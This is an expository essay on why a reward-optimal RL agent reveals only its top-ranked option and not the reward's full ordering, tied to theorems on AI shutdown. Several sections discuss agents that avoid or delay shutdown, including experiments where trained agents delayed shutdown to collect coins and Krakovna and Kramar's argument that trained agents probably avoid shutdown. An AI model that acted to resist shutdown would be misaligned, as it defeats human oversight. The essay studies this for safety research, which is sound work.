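# Why reward-optimal behavior reveals only the top of a reward ordering

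## The claim that a trained agent takes over its reward's whole ranking

Reinforcement learning trains artificial agents by trial and error. An agent acts, a rule called the reward function scores what happens, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Programs that play board games learn this way, and so do many robots and, in the later stages of their training, large language models. Because the reward function can score any course of events, it also ranks them all from best to worst, including the vast majority that a well-trained agent never brings about.

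An agent that always takes the best option available gives direct evidence only of what it ranks first. Its behavior doesn't directly show that training also gave it the rest of the reward's ranking, so that it prefers the second-best outcome to the third and the third to the fourth. Whether it has these preferences matters in AI safety because several theorems about whether agents would resist shutdown assume that an agent either prefers one of any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them.

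### Trajectories, returns and the reward ordering

Researchers usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward for every such step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. A trajectory is one complete course of states and actions, from the start of an episode to its end. Its return is the sum of its rewards after discounting:

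$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

A policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) ranks trajectories with the same starting state by their return, with equal returns tied. This ranking is the reward ordering.

An agent stands at a junction with four corridors, each leading to a room where the episode ends. Each coin in the room is worth one point, with no discounting. Trajectory A leads to 10 coins, B to 6, C to 3 and D to none, so the reward ordering is A, B, C, D. The reward also ranks gambles between trajectories by their expected return. A coin flip between A and D is worth 5 points on average, so it ranks below B and above C. The ranking of gambles depends on the spacing of the returns as well as their order. If room B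 held 4 coins instead of 6, the order of the four trajectories would stay the same, but the coin flip would rank above B.

An optimal policy earns the highest possible expected return. At the junction it goes to A every time, because sending even one episode in ten to B would lower the average from 10 to 9.6. A policy is optimal from the start if it earns the highest expected return from the starting state, whatever it would do in states it never reaches. It is optimal in every state if it would also act best from the states it never reaches. Suppose a door that never closed in training now closes off room A. The option set, meaning the options available in one choice, shrinks from A, B, C and D to B, C and D. A policy that is optimal in every state would go to B, but one that is optimal only from the start might go anywhere.

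Two rewards can share an optimal policy and still rank suboptimal policies differently. Muslimani and colleagues propose a measure for comparing a reward with a person's own ranking. This measure can tell two such rewards apart, which a test of optimal behavior alone could not.

### Preference as reliable choice

To ask whether an agent shares the reward ordering, we need to say what it means for a network to prefer one thing to another. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley notes that preferring an option could mean being disposed to choose it, to feel happier at the prospect of it, or to judge it better, among other things. He uses the first meaning. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would reliably choose X when those were the only two options. If it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y, it lacks a preference between them. This definition applies whether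 or not the agent ever faces that choice.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, defend this usage against a rival on which an agent without a preference sticks with the status quo. They point out that some choices have no status quo. Their definition also fits the way people describe one another. If somebody picks one option seven times out of ten, it would be odd to insist that they prefer it and deliberately take the worse one the other three times. Their main reason is more practical. Given one further condition on how competent agents treat gambles, they can prove that an agent which chooses by chance between X and Y will not give anything up to make either more likely. The definition gives "preference" a meaning that an experimenter can test, though it doesn't settle whether an agent might have a preference that its choices have not yet revealed.

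An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If it is indifferent, any improvement to one option, however small, makes it prefer that option. If it has a preferential gap, the lack of preference survives some improvement or worsening. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) illustrates a gap with ice cream. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint choc chip, yet always take mint choc chip over plain mint. The chips improve the mint without creating a preference between it and pistachio, so there is a gap between pistachio and mint. Other changes can still create a preference, and Thornley reports that adding raisins to the mint would make him choose pistachio. No single score per flavor can reproduce this pattern, because pistachio would have to score the same as both mint and mint choc chip, while mint choc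 chip scored higher than mint.

An agent's preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Completeness is one of the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, the classical account of rational choice under risk. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that the axiom allows indifference. Someone who would be equally satisfied with an apple or a banana meets it, but someone who cannot rank the two, even as equal, does not.

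### Why completeness matters for shutdown

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an agent that pursues goals competently and still lets people switch it off. Thornley proves a simple theorem about it with three trajectories. Shutdown comes late in *l*₁ and *l*₂ and early in *s*. The theorem assumes that the agent prefers *l*₂ to *l*₁, since an agent with no preferences among trajectories of equal length would be useless, and that its preferences are complete. If the agent lacks a preference between *s* and *l*₁, completeness makes it exactly indifferent between them, so it must prefer *l*₂ to *s*. If it lacks a preference between *s* and *l*₂, then by the same reasoning it must prefer *s* to *l*₁. So it can lack a preference between *s* and at most one of the long trajectories. The same is true of a longer list, such as one where the agent earns one, two, three or four dollars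 before a late shutdown. It will have a preference in every comparison with *s* except perhaps one. An agent that prefers some late shutdowns to some early ones plausibly has an incentive to keep people from pressing the button. The proof fails at its first step if the agent has preferential gaps, because it can then lack a preference between *s* and *l*₁ without being exactly indifferent between them.

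Cullen and colleagues also find the completeness assumption in the other shutdown theorems they review. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that, completeness aside, such theorems need much more before they bear on catastrophic risk, since an agent might, for instance, take a request to shut down as a sign that carrying on is dangerous. But the three-trajectory theorem does not apply at all to an agent whose preferences have gaps, so it matters whether training on a reward closes those gaps.

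### The argument and its weak step

The case for thinking that it does, and that the agent's ranking then matches the reward's, runs as follows:

1. The reward ranks every pair of trajectories.
2. Training makes the policy optimal for that reward, or nearly so.
3. An optimal policy chooses as the ranking says.

Therefore the policy's preferences are complete, and they match the reward. Call this the inheritance claim.

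Premise 1 is close to a fact of arithmetic, because returns are real numbers, and of any two real numbers either one is larger or they are equal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) treats this as a drawback of expressing goals as rewards, since a designer who finds a walk on the beach and a breakfast incommensurable can't express that in a reward function, which puts both on a single scale. One could also doubt that a scoring rule written for one set of tasks gives meaningful numbers to trajectories far outside them. But even if the premise holds, it describes only the reward function, and the problem lies in inferring that the agent has the same ranking.

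Small experiments offer some support for premise 2. Cullen and colleagues trained agents on an ordinary reward, equal to the value of the coins they collected, in mazes of at most five by five cells, each with a button that delayed shutdown. On the training mazes, agents trained with one learning algorithm collected about 95% of the coin value available for the trajectory length they chose, and agents trained with another collected 91%. The researchers also measured the randomness of that choice by its Shannon entropy, which is zero when an agent always picks the same length and, with two lengths available, one when it picks each half the time. Both sets of agents scored 0.000, so conventional training did make them settle on one length in each maze. On mazes held out of training, however, the same agents collected less than 75% of the available coins, so "optimal or nearly so" is a much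 less accurate description of their behavior there.

The remaining premise, that an optimal policy chooses according to the ranking, has two readings. On the narrow reading, an optimal policy takes the option with the highest return in the choices that training presents, which is true more or less by definition. On the wide reading, it would take the option with the higher return in any choice, including one between B and C alone. The inheritance claim needs the wide reading, because preference concerns what an agent would choose between any two options. But optimality in training supports only the narrow one. If all four corridors are open in every episode, a policy that always goes to A is optimal, regardless of what it would do if only B and C were open.

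The same thing happens in Cullen and colleagues' language-model version of the coin task. Their example prompt describes a coin of value 4, which the agent can reach only by delaying shutdown, and a coin of value 2. It lists five courses of action, worth 4, 2, 2, 0 and 0 under the ordinary reward. Models trained on that reward soon delayed shutdown and took the larger coin every time. The larger coin was always available in that prompt, so no model had to choose between the smaller coin and nothing.

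A defender of the wider reading can appeal to generalization with some force. Thorstad discusses a model by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) in which training fixes behavior only in the states the agent visits during training, and every reward function that fits those states is equally likely to be the one the agent learns. He finds this implausible for current systems, which learn features of situations and apply them to new ones. He writes that an AI model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. That seems right, and it probably means that many agents trained to collect coins would take 6 over 3 if offered the choice. But this inference rests on what the network has learned about coins and how varied its training was, not on the optimality of its behavior.

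### Complete preferences and the reward's preferences

The conclusion of the inheritance claim also combines a claim about the form of the policy's preferences, that they are complete and so have no gaps, with a claim about their content, that they match the reward. Either can be true without the other. An agent at the junction might go to A whenever it can but, with A gone, reliably take D over C, D over B and C over B. Its preferences are complete, but below the top they reverse the reward's ordering. Another agent might prefer A to everything and B to C, but pick at random between D and B and between D and C. Every preference it has agrees with the reward, but it has a gap, because its lack of preference between C and D survives an improvement from C to B. Both agents are optimal from the start, and an observer who only saw them at the junction with all four corridors open could not tell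 them apart.

An agent can easily have complete preferences in the behavioral sense. If an operator runs a network by always taking its most probable action, the network will choose reliably between any two options it is given, barring exact ties and provided the order of presentation makes no difference. By Thornley's definition, its preferences are then complete. An untrained network with random weights would pass the same test, and its preferences might well be cyclic. So even if a trained agent's preferences have no gaps, the reward need not be the reason.

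The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. For example, rewarding a robot for picking up trash reinforces its routines for recognizing and seeking out trash. The essay disputes the view behind the claim, which it attributes to most practitioners, that reward encodes how good states and actions are relative to one another, as if the agent read off those values and adopted them. If the essay is right, the 3 that the reward function would assign to C has no effect on an agent that never takes C in training. Most learning algorithms do try inferior options during training, so the lower numbers may have some effect, but how much is an empirical question.

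The closest published passage to the inheritance claim is in Thornley's 2025 paper, and it is much more careful. Thornley proposes training agents to lack preferences between trajectories of different lengths, and in this passage he considers a worry about that proposal. He notes that agents often train in Markov decision processes, which always have a deterministic optimal policy, so agents trained to optimality in them "may deterministically choose a particular action in each state". He adds that such agents have complete preferences, given the behavioral notion of preference. His solution is to train agents in settings where they have only partial information and the best policy is to choose randomly between lengths.

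The "may" is correct because a Markov decision process can have several optimal policies. Abel and colleagues note that at least one is always deterministic, but if room B also held 10 coins, any mixture of A and B would be optimal too. Thornley also cites a theorem by Bowling and colleagues, but it does not address trained policies. It states which preferences a reward can represent, namely those that satisfy the four classical axioms and a fifth about how preferences carry over time. The passage also contains only a claim about completeness, and nothing about the reward's content.

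The policy takes "a particular action in each state", but even completeness requires a preference between every pair of options. Inferring those preferences from the policy's actions requires, for each pair, a state where those two options are the only ones and the policy still chooses reliably. The junction has only one state with a choice, and that state offers four options at once.

The inheritance claim therefore does not follow from optimality at the junction, which requires a policy to take A but does not require it to rank B, C and D. If the policy ranks those three as the reward does, the explanation must lie in other choices it faced in training or in how it generalizes.

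## What choosing the best option says about the others

An agent faces n options and always chooses A. Suppose, in the inheritance claim's favor, that it would still choose A if some of the rejected options were missing, so that it would also take A over B alone. Its behavior then settles the n − 1 pairs that include A. Since n options form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the number still open is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}-(n-1)=\frac{(n-1)(n-2)}{2}$$

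The options below A could come in any order, so (n − 1)! strict rankings, meaning rankings without ties, have A at the top.

The junction has four options, which form six pairs. When the agent goes to A, that settles the three pairs that include A and leaves open B against C, B against D and C against D. Six strict rankings put A first, and the coin ordering is one of them. With ten options, choosing A settles 9 of the 45 pairs and leaves 36 open, and 362,880 strict rankings put A first. With n options, the share of pairs left open is (n − 2)/n, which is half for four options, 80% for ten and 98% for a hundred. Seeing the agent repeat the same choice doesn't settle any more pairs.

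The agent need not rank the other options at all. It could prefer A to each of the others, have no preference between any two of B, C and D, and never take an option when it prefers another that is available. With all four corridors open, this agent always goes to A, just like an agent with the full coin ordering. Their behavior differs only when A is closed, because this agent might then pick B, C or D at random.

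Each of the three pairs among B, C and D could have a preference in either direction or no preference. That makes 27 possible patterns, and going to A is compatible with all of them. Only six are strict rankings, and two are cycles, such as B over C, C over D and D over B.

Where the agent lacks a preference, its choice of A also doesn't show whether it is indifferent or has a preferential gap. An experimenter could find out by closing A and putting a seventh coin in room B. If A stays open, both kinds of agent still go to A, so the extra coin doesn't distinguish them.

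### One policy that is optimal for two rewards

Likewise, a policy can be optimal for a reward without ranking trajectories as that reward does. The coin reward gives A, B, C and D returns of 10, 6, 3 and 0. Let a second reward give them 10, 3, 6 and 0, which swaps B and C. A policy that always goes to A is optimal for both. If optimality required a policy to share the reward's ranking, this policy would have to prefer B to C and also C to B, but no agent can reliably choose each over the other.

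The proof needs only one pair of rewards. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer rewards from behavior, have worked out in general which rewards fit a given optimal policy. They use the field's methods to study what animals seek and to train machines from demonstrations. For both purposes, they need to know how much a policy reveals about the reward it optimizes.

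### The rewards that fit an optimal policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their condition for rewards that depend only on the state. Label the policy's action in every state *a*₁, and let *V* list the expected discounted return from each state if the agent follows the policy. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every state *i* and every other action *a*,

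$$\big(P_{a_1}(i)-P_a(i)\big)\,V\ge 0$$

where *P*ₐ(*i*) lists the probabilities of the next states after action *a* in state *i*. In words, the agent can't gain by deviating from the policy for one step and then returning to it.

Each inequality compares the policy's action with one alternative, so none compares two alternatives with each other. At the junction, they require only that the reward for room A be at least as high as each of the rewards for B, C and D.

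Some rewards that satisfy the condition are useless, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Excluding that reward doesn't help much, because Komanduru and Honorio show that if some reward makes the policy strictly better than each alternative, then infinitely many do, even if rewards that differ only in scale count as one. Such a reward exists for the choice at the junction.

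Ng and Russell call the problem degeneracy and suggest using a further criterion to choose among the rewards that fit. Their heuristics favor a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. In the version that Komanduru and Honorio restate, the method maximizes the margin between the policy's action and the next best one, subtracts a penalty for large rewards and caps their size. At the junction, with a cap of 10 and a light penalty, the method gives A a reward of 10 and each of the other rooms −10. With a somewhat heavier penalty, it gives A 10 and the others 0. B, C and D tie in both cases because only the gap between A and the best of the rest counts toward the margin. If the agent had trained on the coin reward, this method would correctly rank A first but would not recover the differences between the other rooms' rewards of 6, 3 and 0.

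Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit formula for the fitting rewards, which they take from *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Leaving out their index for time, a reward fits if and only if it has the form

$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-\Delta(s,a)$$

Here *V* can assign any value to each state, and Δ is an action's shortfall, or how much the agent loses by taking it. The shortfall is zero for actions that the policy takes and can be any non-negative number for the rest. The coin reward has shortfalls of 4, 7 and 10 for B, C and D, and the swapped reward has 7, 4 and 10. The formula does not tie the shortfalls to one another, so they can come in any order.

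An optimal policy might also divide its choices between several optimal actions, for instance by going to A 90% of the time and to an equally good room the other 10%. These proportions reveal nothing more about the reward. Metelli and colleagues note that it matters only whether the policy ever takes a given action, because an optimal policy takes only optimal actions.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contrasts complete preferences with partly specified ones. Complete preferences that satisfy its axioms determine a unique reward for any given discount factor, whereas Ng and Russell's theorem starts from partly specified preferences and so yields a set of rewards. The choice at the junction also specifies preferences only partly. The only comparisons shared by all rewards that make A the unique best option are A above B, A above C and A above D. This is the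 partial ranking of the agent that picks at random when A is closed.

The inheritance claim also covers nearly optimal policies, but we can infer less about the reward from them. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines the set of rewards that fit an expert's behavior, both when the expert is optimal and when its loss lies within a known range. Suppose an agent always goes to A, and we know only that it loses at most half a point compared with the best policy. A reward of 10 for A and 10.4 for B fits this behavior, so we cannot be sure that A is the best option.

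### What the policy does determine

It would be wrong to conclude that an optimal policy reveals nothing about the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly what it determines, assuming unlimited data. Their answer uses the idea of an optimality-preserving transformation, which is a change to the reward that leaves the set of optimal actions in every state as it was. Formally, such a transformation turns a reward *R*₁ into *R*₂ if there is some function Ψ on states for which

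$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Psi(s')\big]\le\Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under *R*₁.

To construct a reward function with the same optimal actions, choose any number Ψ(*s*) as the new value of each state. Then set the rewards so that each originally optimal action achieves this value exactly and every other action falls short by any positive amount. In the junction example, let Ψ be 10 at the start and 0 once the episode is over. The reward for room A must then be 10, while B, C and D can each have any reward below 10, such as 3, 6 and 0, or −1,000, 9.99 and 5.

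Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy determines the reward up to these transformations if it takes every optimal action with positive probability. They call such a policy maximally supportive. To see why they need this condition, suppose room B also holds 10 coins. A policy that always goes to A would be optimal whether B held 10 coins or 6, so nobody could tell from its behavior whether B ties with A or ranks below it. A policy that sometimes goes to A and sometimes to B, and never to C or D, does reveal the tie.

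A maximally supportive policy separates the optimal actions from the rest in each state. Skalse and colleagues show that a complete list of the optimal policies leaves exactly the same ambiguity about the reward as this one policy does. A designer can also use their theorem to work out how much error a reward can contain without changing which policies are optimal. If someone miscounted the coins in rooms B and C, the optimal policy would stay the same as long as both counts were below 10.

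### Keeping the whole ordering or only the top

Some changes to a reward preserve much more than the top. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied one that is now known as potential shaping. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for every step:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

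The potential is zero where the episode ends. Designers can use the extra rewards to guide learning, for example by giving them when an agent makes progress toward a goal.

To show what shaping does at the junction, we split each trajectory into two steps, one from the junction into a corridor and one from the corridor into the room with the coins. We give the junction a potential of 2 and corridors A, B, C and D potentials of 0, 5, 1 and 7, still with no discounting. Entering corridor B now earns 5 − 2 = 3 points, and going on to the room earns 6 − 5 = 1 point, for a total of 4. The table compares this shaping with the swap of B and C.

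| Choice | Original return | Shaped rewards, step by step | Shaped return | Return after swapping B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −2, then 10 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 3, then 1 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | −1, then 2 | 1 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 5, then −7 | −2 | 0 |
| Coin flip between A and D | 5 | | 3 | 5 |

Shaping makes D look best on the first step, but the second step subtracts what the corridor's potential added. Each return falls by 2, the potential of the starting state. The expected return of every policy, including those that choose at random, also falls by 2, so the coin flip still ranks between B and C. After the swap, A is still best, but always going to C and the coin flip both now beat always going to B.

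Two rewards have the same policy ordering if they rank all policies alike by expected return. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states that such rewards also have the same optimal policies, because these are the policies at the top of the ordering. The reverse does not hold, as the swap shows. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards share optimal policies if and only if an optimality-preserving transformation connects them. Two rewards that share the whole policy ordering can differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant and redistribution, a change that matters only when chance affects where an action leads.

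Redistribution aside, a designer who wants to keep the whole policy ordering at the junction can only multiply the four returns by a positive constant and shift them all by the same amount. The gaps from A to B, B to C and C to D therefore stay in the ratio 4 to 3 to 3. If only the optimal policy has to stay the same, the designer can pick any four returns as long as A's is the largest. For example, lowering B's return from 6 to 4 leaves A optimal but changes the policy ordering, because it puts the coin flip above B.

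Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of a step while keeping the average fixed. Suppose corridor B leads with equal chance to a room with 4 coins or one with 8. Replacing these amounts with 0 and 12 keeps the average at 6, so no policy's expected return changes. But the ranking of trajectories does change, because the lucky trajectory through B used to rank below A, with 8 points against 10, and now ranks above it with 12. So when outcomes depend on chance, an agent could rank every policy exactly as the reward does without being committed to the reward's ranking of individual trajectories.

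These results are consistent with the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, which shows that potential shaping, apart from positive linear transformations, is necessary for preserving optimal policies when nothing further is assumed about the environment. Many more changes are safe in an environment we know. At a junction where A is always open, for example, swapping B and C preserves the optimal policy, even though the swap is neither potential shaping nor a positive linear transformation. If A might be closed, the swap is no longer safe, because it changes the best choice from B to C when A is closed. Shaping preserves the best choice whether A is open or closed.

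### From optimality to a trained network

An outside observer would find many rewards that fit an agent's behavior. Developers usually know which reward they used, but the gap in the inheritance claim remains. The coin reward and the swapped reward have the same optimal policy at the junction. If we know only that training delivered an optimal policy, we learn nothing more about what the agent would do if offered only B and C by finding out which of the two rewards was used. Any systematic difference between agents trained on the two rewards has to come from how training reached the policy. In early episodes, for instance, one agent may have received 6 points for B and 3 for C, while the other received 3 for B and 6 for C.

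Lower-ranked options can also affect the result if training stops short of the optimum. Skalse and colleagues point out that learning algorithms often aren't guaranteed to find a globally optimal policy, so it may be prudent to get the whole policy ordering right. If an agent never discovered room A, the coin reward would favor B and the swapped reward would favor C.

An observer can also narrow the set of possible rewards by using more information than one optimal policy in one fixed environment provides. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proves that the set can only shrink as the observer adds demonstrations from several suboptimal agents. Policies that are noisy by design can reveal the whole policy ordering. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that observing an agent in several environments also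 reduces the ambiguity.

Two programs can both behave optimally while storing different amounts of information about the reward. The first stores only the instruction to take corridor A at the junction, so it records which corridor is best and nothing else about the reward. The second stores the expected return of each corridor (10, 6, 3 and 0) and takes the open corridor with the highest return. Both are optimal while A is open. If A closes, the second program takes B, but the first has no instruction that applies. Skalse and colleagues prove that a table of expected returns for every state and action determines the reward up to redistribution, so the second program retains nearly all the information in the reward.

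A trained network might resemble either program, or neither. The theorems show that a network can be optimal even if it has no ranking of B, C and D, or has one that contradicts the reward. They don't show that trained networks actually lack a ranking, and a network that learned by estimating returns may well have something close to the second program's table.

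## Situations that the optimal policy never enters

An agent that always goes to A at the junction shows which of the four options it takes when all are open. When choices come one after another, an agent that acts optimally from the start may never reach some of them, so its behavior may not reveal even the best option at those choices.

### A choice that never comes up

Suppose the agent starts in a hallway with two doors. The left door leads to A, with its 10 coins, and the episode ends there. The right door leads to a second room, where the agent can take B, worth 6, or C, worth 3. A policy specifies what the agent would do in both places, so four policies leave nothing to chance:

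| In the hallway | In the second room | Return from the hallway | Return from the second room |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | B | 10 | 6 |
| left | C | 10 | 3 |
| right | B | 6 | 6 |
| right | C | 3 | 3 |

Both policies that go left earn 10, and so does a policy that goes left but would toss a coin in the second room. All of them are optimal from the starting state, but only the policy in the first row is optimal in every state.

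The formula for a policy's expected return from the start shows why:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)$$

Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, *r*(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward for doing so, and *d* is the expected number of visits to the state, with later visits discounted. If the policy never enters a state, *d* is zero there, so what the policy would do in that state doesn't affect the sum. Switching from C to B in the second room leaves the return at 10. A learning algorithm that samples only this policy's episodes gets no signal to make the switch. Most algorithms also explore, though, so they may have sampled the second room earlier in training.

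Because going left is optimal, we know that neither B nor C in the second room is worth more than 10. Otherwise the agent could do better by going right. To see this, though, we have to consider changes in both rooms at once. Suppose B held 20 coins and the agent's policy was to go left but take C in the second room. Going right and still taking C would earn only 3, and switching to B but still going left would still earn 10. The agent would have to make both changes to earn 20. Ng and Russell's condition applies in every state, so this policy fails it in the second room, where switching from C to B gains 17 coins. We would miss the problem if we checked only one-step changes along the agent's actual path.

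With the original coins, a policy that is optimal in every state must take B in the second room. If the agent's preferences are transitive, this determines the whole ranking in such a small tree, because the agent passes up B for A in the hallway and takes B over C in the second room. If the second room also contains D, which is worth nothing, the policy must still take B there, whether the agent prefers C to D or D to C. Optimality in every state determines only the best option in each option set, so it leaves the order of C and D open.

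### Solved games and empty threats

People who study board games make the same distinction. A game is weakly solved if somebody has found a strategy that guarantees the best achievable result from the opening position, and strongly solved if the best play is known from every legal position. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007 by proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but they had to examine only a small fraction of them for the proof. A weak solution must include a reply to every move the opponent might make, but it can leave out positions that arise only if the player using it departs from it. A program that relied on the solution alone might have no move to play in those positions.

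A strong solution of a game gives a best move in every position, like a policy that is optimal in every state. If it also records the value of every position, as the program that stores each corridor's return does, a player can use it to compare two bad moves.

Game theorists make a similar distinction between kinds of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose a shop owner threatens a price war if a rival opens next door. If the rival stays away, the owner earns 5 and the rival earns nothing. If the rival opens, both earn 2 if the owner accepts it, and both lose 1 if the owner starts a price war. A rival who expects a price war does best to stay away, and the owner loses nothing by making a threat that never has to be carried out. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though the owner would do better to accept the rival if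 it did open.

Reinhard Selten's concept of subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes empty threats of this kind by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that could be a game of its own, including parts that no player reaches. The hallway is a one-player case. Going left is an equilibrium whether the agent would take B or C in the second room, since no other policy earns more from the start, but it is subgame perfect only if the agent would take B.

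Selten later proposed making unreached choices count by assuming that players make small mistakes. Suppose the agent means to go left but opens the right door with probability ε. Its expected return is 10(1 − ε) + 6ε if it would take B in the second room, and 10(1 − ε) + 3ε if it would take C. The difference is 3ε, so only B is optimal if there is any chance of a mistake. But the incentive can be very weak. With one mistake in a hundred episodes, the agent earns 9.96 on average with B and 9.93 with C, which is still 99.7% of the maximum. Training that stops near the optimum could easily leave the agent choosing C.

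Mistakes in the second room itself don't reveal the order of C and D if the agent aims for B but slips into each of the others with a small fixed probability, because those probabilities don't depend on how it ranks them. Roger Myerson later suggested a refinement in which players make worse mistakes less often. An agent that erred this way would end up in D less often than in C, which would reveal that it ranks C above D.

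### From free rewards to a prediction about shutdown

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) uses the fact that training leaves behavior in some states open to make a prediction about those states. The paper assumes that a trained agent learns a goal, modeled as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. It calls a reward function training-compatible if, in every state the agent visited in training, the action the agent takes there has the highest expected reward. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end are both training-compatible.

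Rewards in unvisited states had no effect on training. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that rearranging those rewards among the unvisited states still gives a training-compatible reward function. This is right if the agent could not have reached the unvisited states from the ones it visited. If it could have, some rearrangements would change the optimal policy. In the hallway, for example, a reward of more than 10 for B would make the right door a better choice than the left.

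Their setting is a new state in which one action certainly shuts the agent down, while the other actions keep it running. Shutdown leads to a final state whose reward the agent collects once. If it keeps running, it can reach recurrent states, meaning states that it can return to again and again. Let *V* be the expected number of visits to a recurrent state, with later visits discounted, under a policy that keeps going back. With a high enough discount factor, *V* is greater than 1. If shutting down is optimal, its reward must be at least as high as what the agent could earn by going back repeatedly:

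$$r_{\text{off}}\ge V\,r_{\text{rec}}$$

Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown suboptimal, because shutdown then earns the smaller reward, while going back repeatedly to the recurrent state earns *V* times the larger one. For example, if the discount factor is 0.8 and the agent can stay in the recurrent state from the next step onward, *V* is 5. With a reward of 8 for shutdown and 1 for the recurrent state, shutting down earns 8 and staying on earns 5. After the swap, shutting down earns 1 and staying on earns 40. These totals leave out the one-step delay, which shrinks both by the same factor and so doesn't affect the comparison.

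Every reward function that favors shutdown has a counterpart that favors staying on, but the reverse isn't true. With rewards of 2 for shutdown and 1 for the recurrent state, staying on yields 5 and shutdown yields 2. After the swap, staying on yields 10 and shutdown yields 1, so staying on is still better. If there are *n* suitable recurrent states, each reward function that favors shutdown has *n* counterparts that favor staying on, one for each state that could receive the high reward. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the reward functions therefore favor avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90% with nine recurrent states.

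To turn this share into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar must assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any of the compatible reward functions, which Thorstad finds implausible. They also assume finitely many states and actions, nonnegative rewards, a high discount factor, and no path from the new state back to any state seen in training.

Thorstad illustrates what the assumption of equal chances would imply with an agent that finds an unattended pet snake for the first time. However much experience the agent had of leaving other people's property alone, it would be at most 50% likely to walk away, and even less likely if it could also think of using the snake to scare children. He adds that the assumption needs a more exact statement when there are infinitely many possible reward functions. He also notes that Krakovna and Kramar don't argue that the situations they model are common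 or that avoiding shutdown in them would be catastrophic. In an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad also objects that theorems like theirs concern goals such as staying switched on, which falls short of seeking power.

Krakovna and Kramar anticipated part of this. They list the random choice of a goal as a simplifying assumption and call for research on how likely it is to hold. CoinRun gives a reason to doubt it. The trained agent ignored a coin placed elsewhere and ran to the end of the level, whereas an agent whose goal had random rewards in the new levels would probably have gone somewhere arbitrary.

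The result can still hold, in weaker form, when the reward functions are not equally likely. If experience makes each shutdown-favoring reward function up to *k* times as likely as any of its counterparts, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is still at least *n*/(*n* + *k*). With nine recurrent states, this lower bound is 90% when *k* is 1, about 47% when *k* is 10 and about 8% when *k* is 100. The disagreement is therefore largely about how far training on related situations carries over to the new one. Thorstad expects a good deal to carry over, especially if somebody makes an urgent request and gives good reasons for it. He also accepts that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests, and that more of it could improve safety.

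Doubts about the inheritance claim rest on the same free rewards but need much weaker assumptions than a prediction does. Optimality from the start doesn't settle whether B ranks above C if even one training-compatible reward function ranks C higher, however unlikely an agent is to learn it. A prediction depends on how likely an agent is to learn each reward function. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent has learned some reward function, which would give it complete preferences, though in unvisited states these may have nothing to do with the training reward. Anyone who doubts that a trained policy has any ranking in such states can't rely on their theorem to predict that it will avoid shutdown.

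### Strong players in unfamiliar positions

In some games, a solver can identify the best moves in any position, so it is possible to measure how well a trained policy plays in positions it would not usually reach. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) studied agents that learn as AlphaZero did, by playing against themselves and using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. One of the games was Chomp. Players take turns removing a square from a grid along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses. On a board of 10 by 11 squares, agents that had extra training on the solver's moves played 60 games against themselves. They had a winning move available 793 times and found one every time. The paper then tested them on positions produced by random legal moves. A winning move existed in 35 of these,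 and the agents found one in 29, or 83%.

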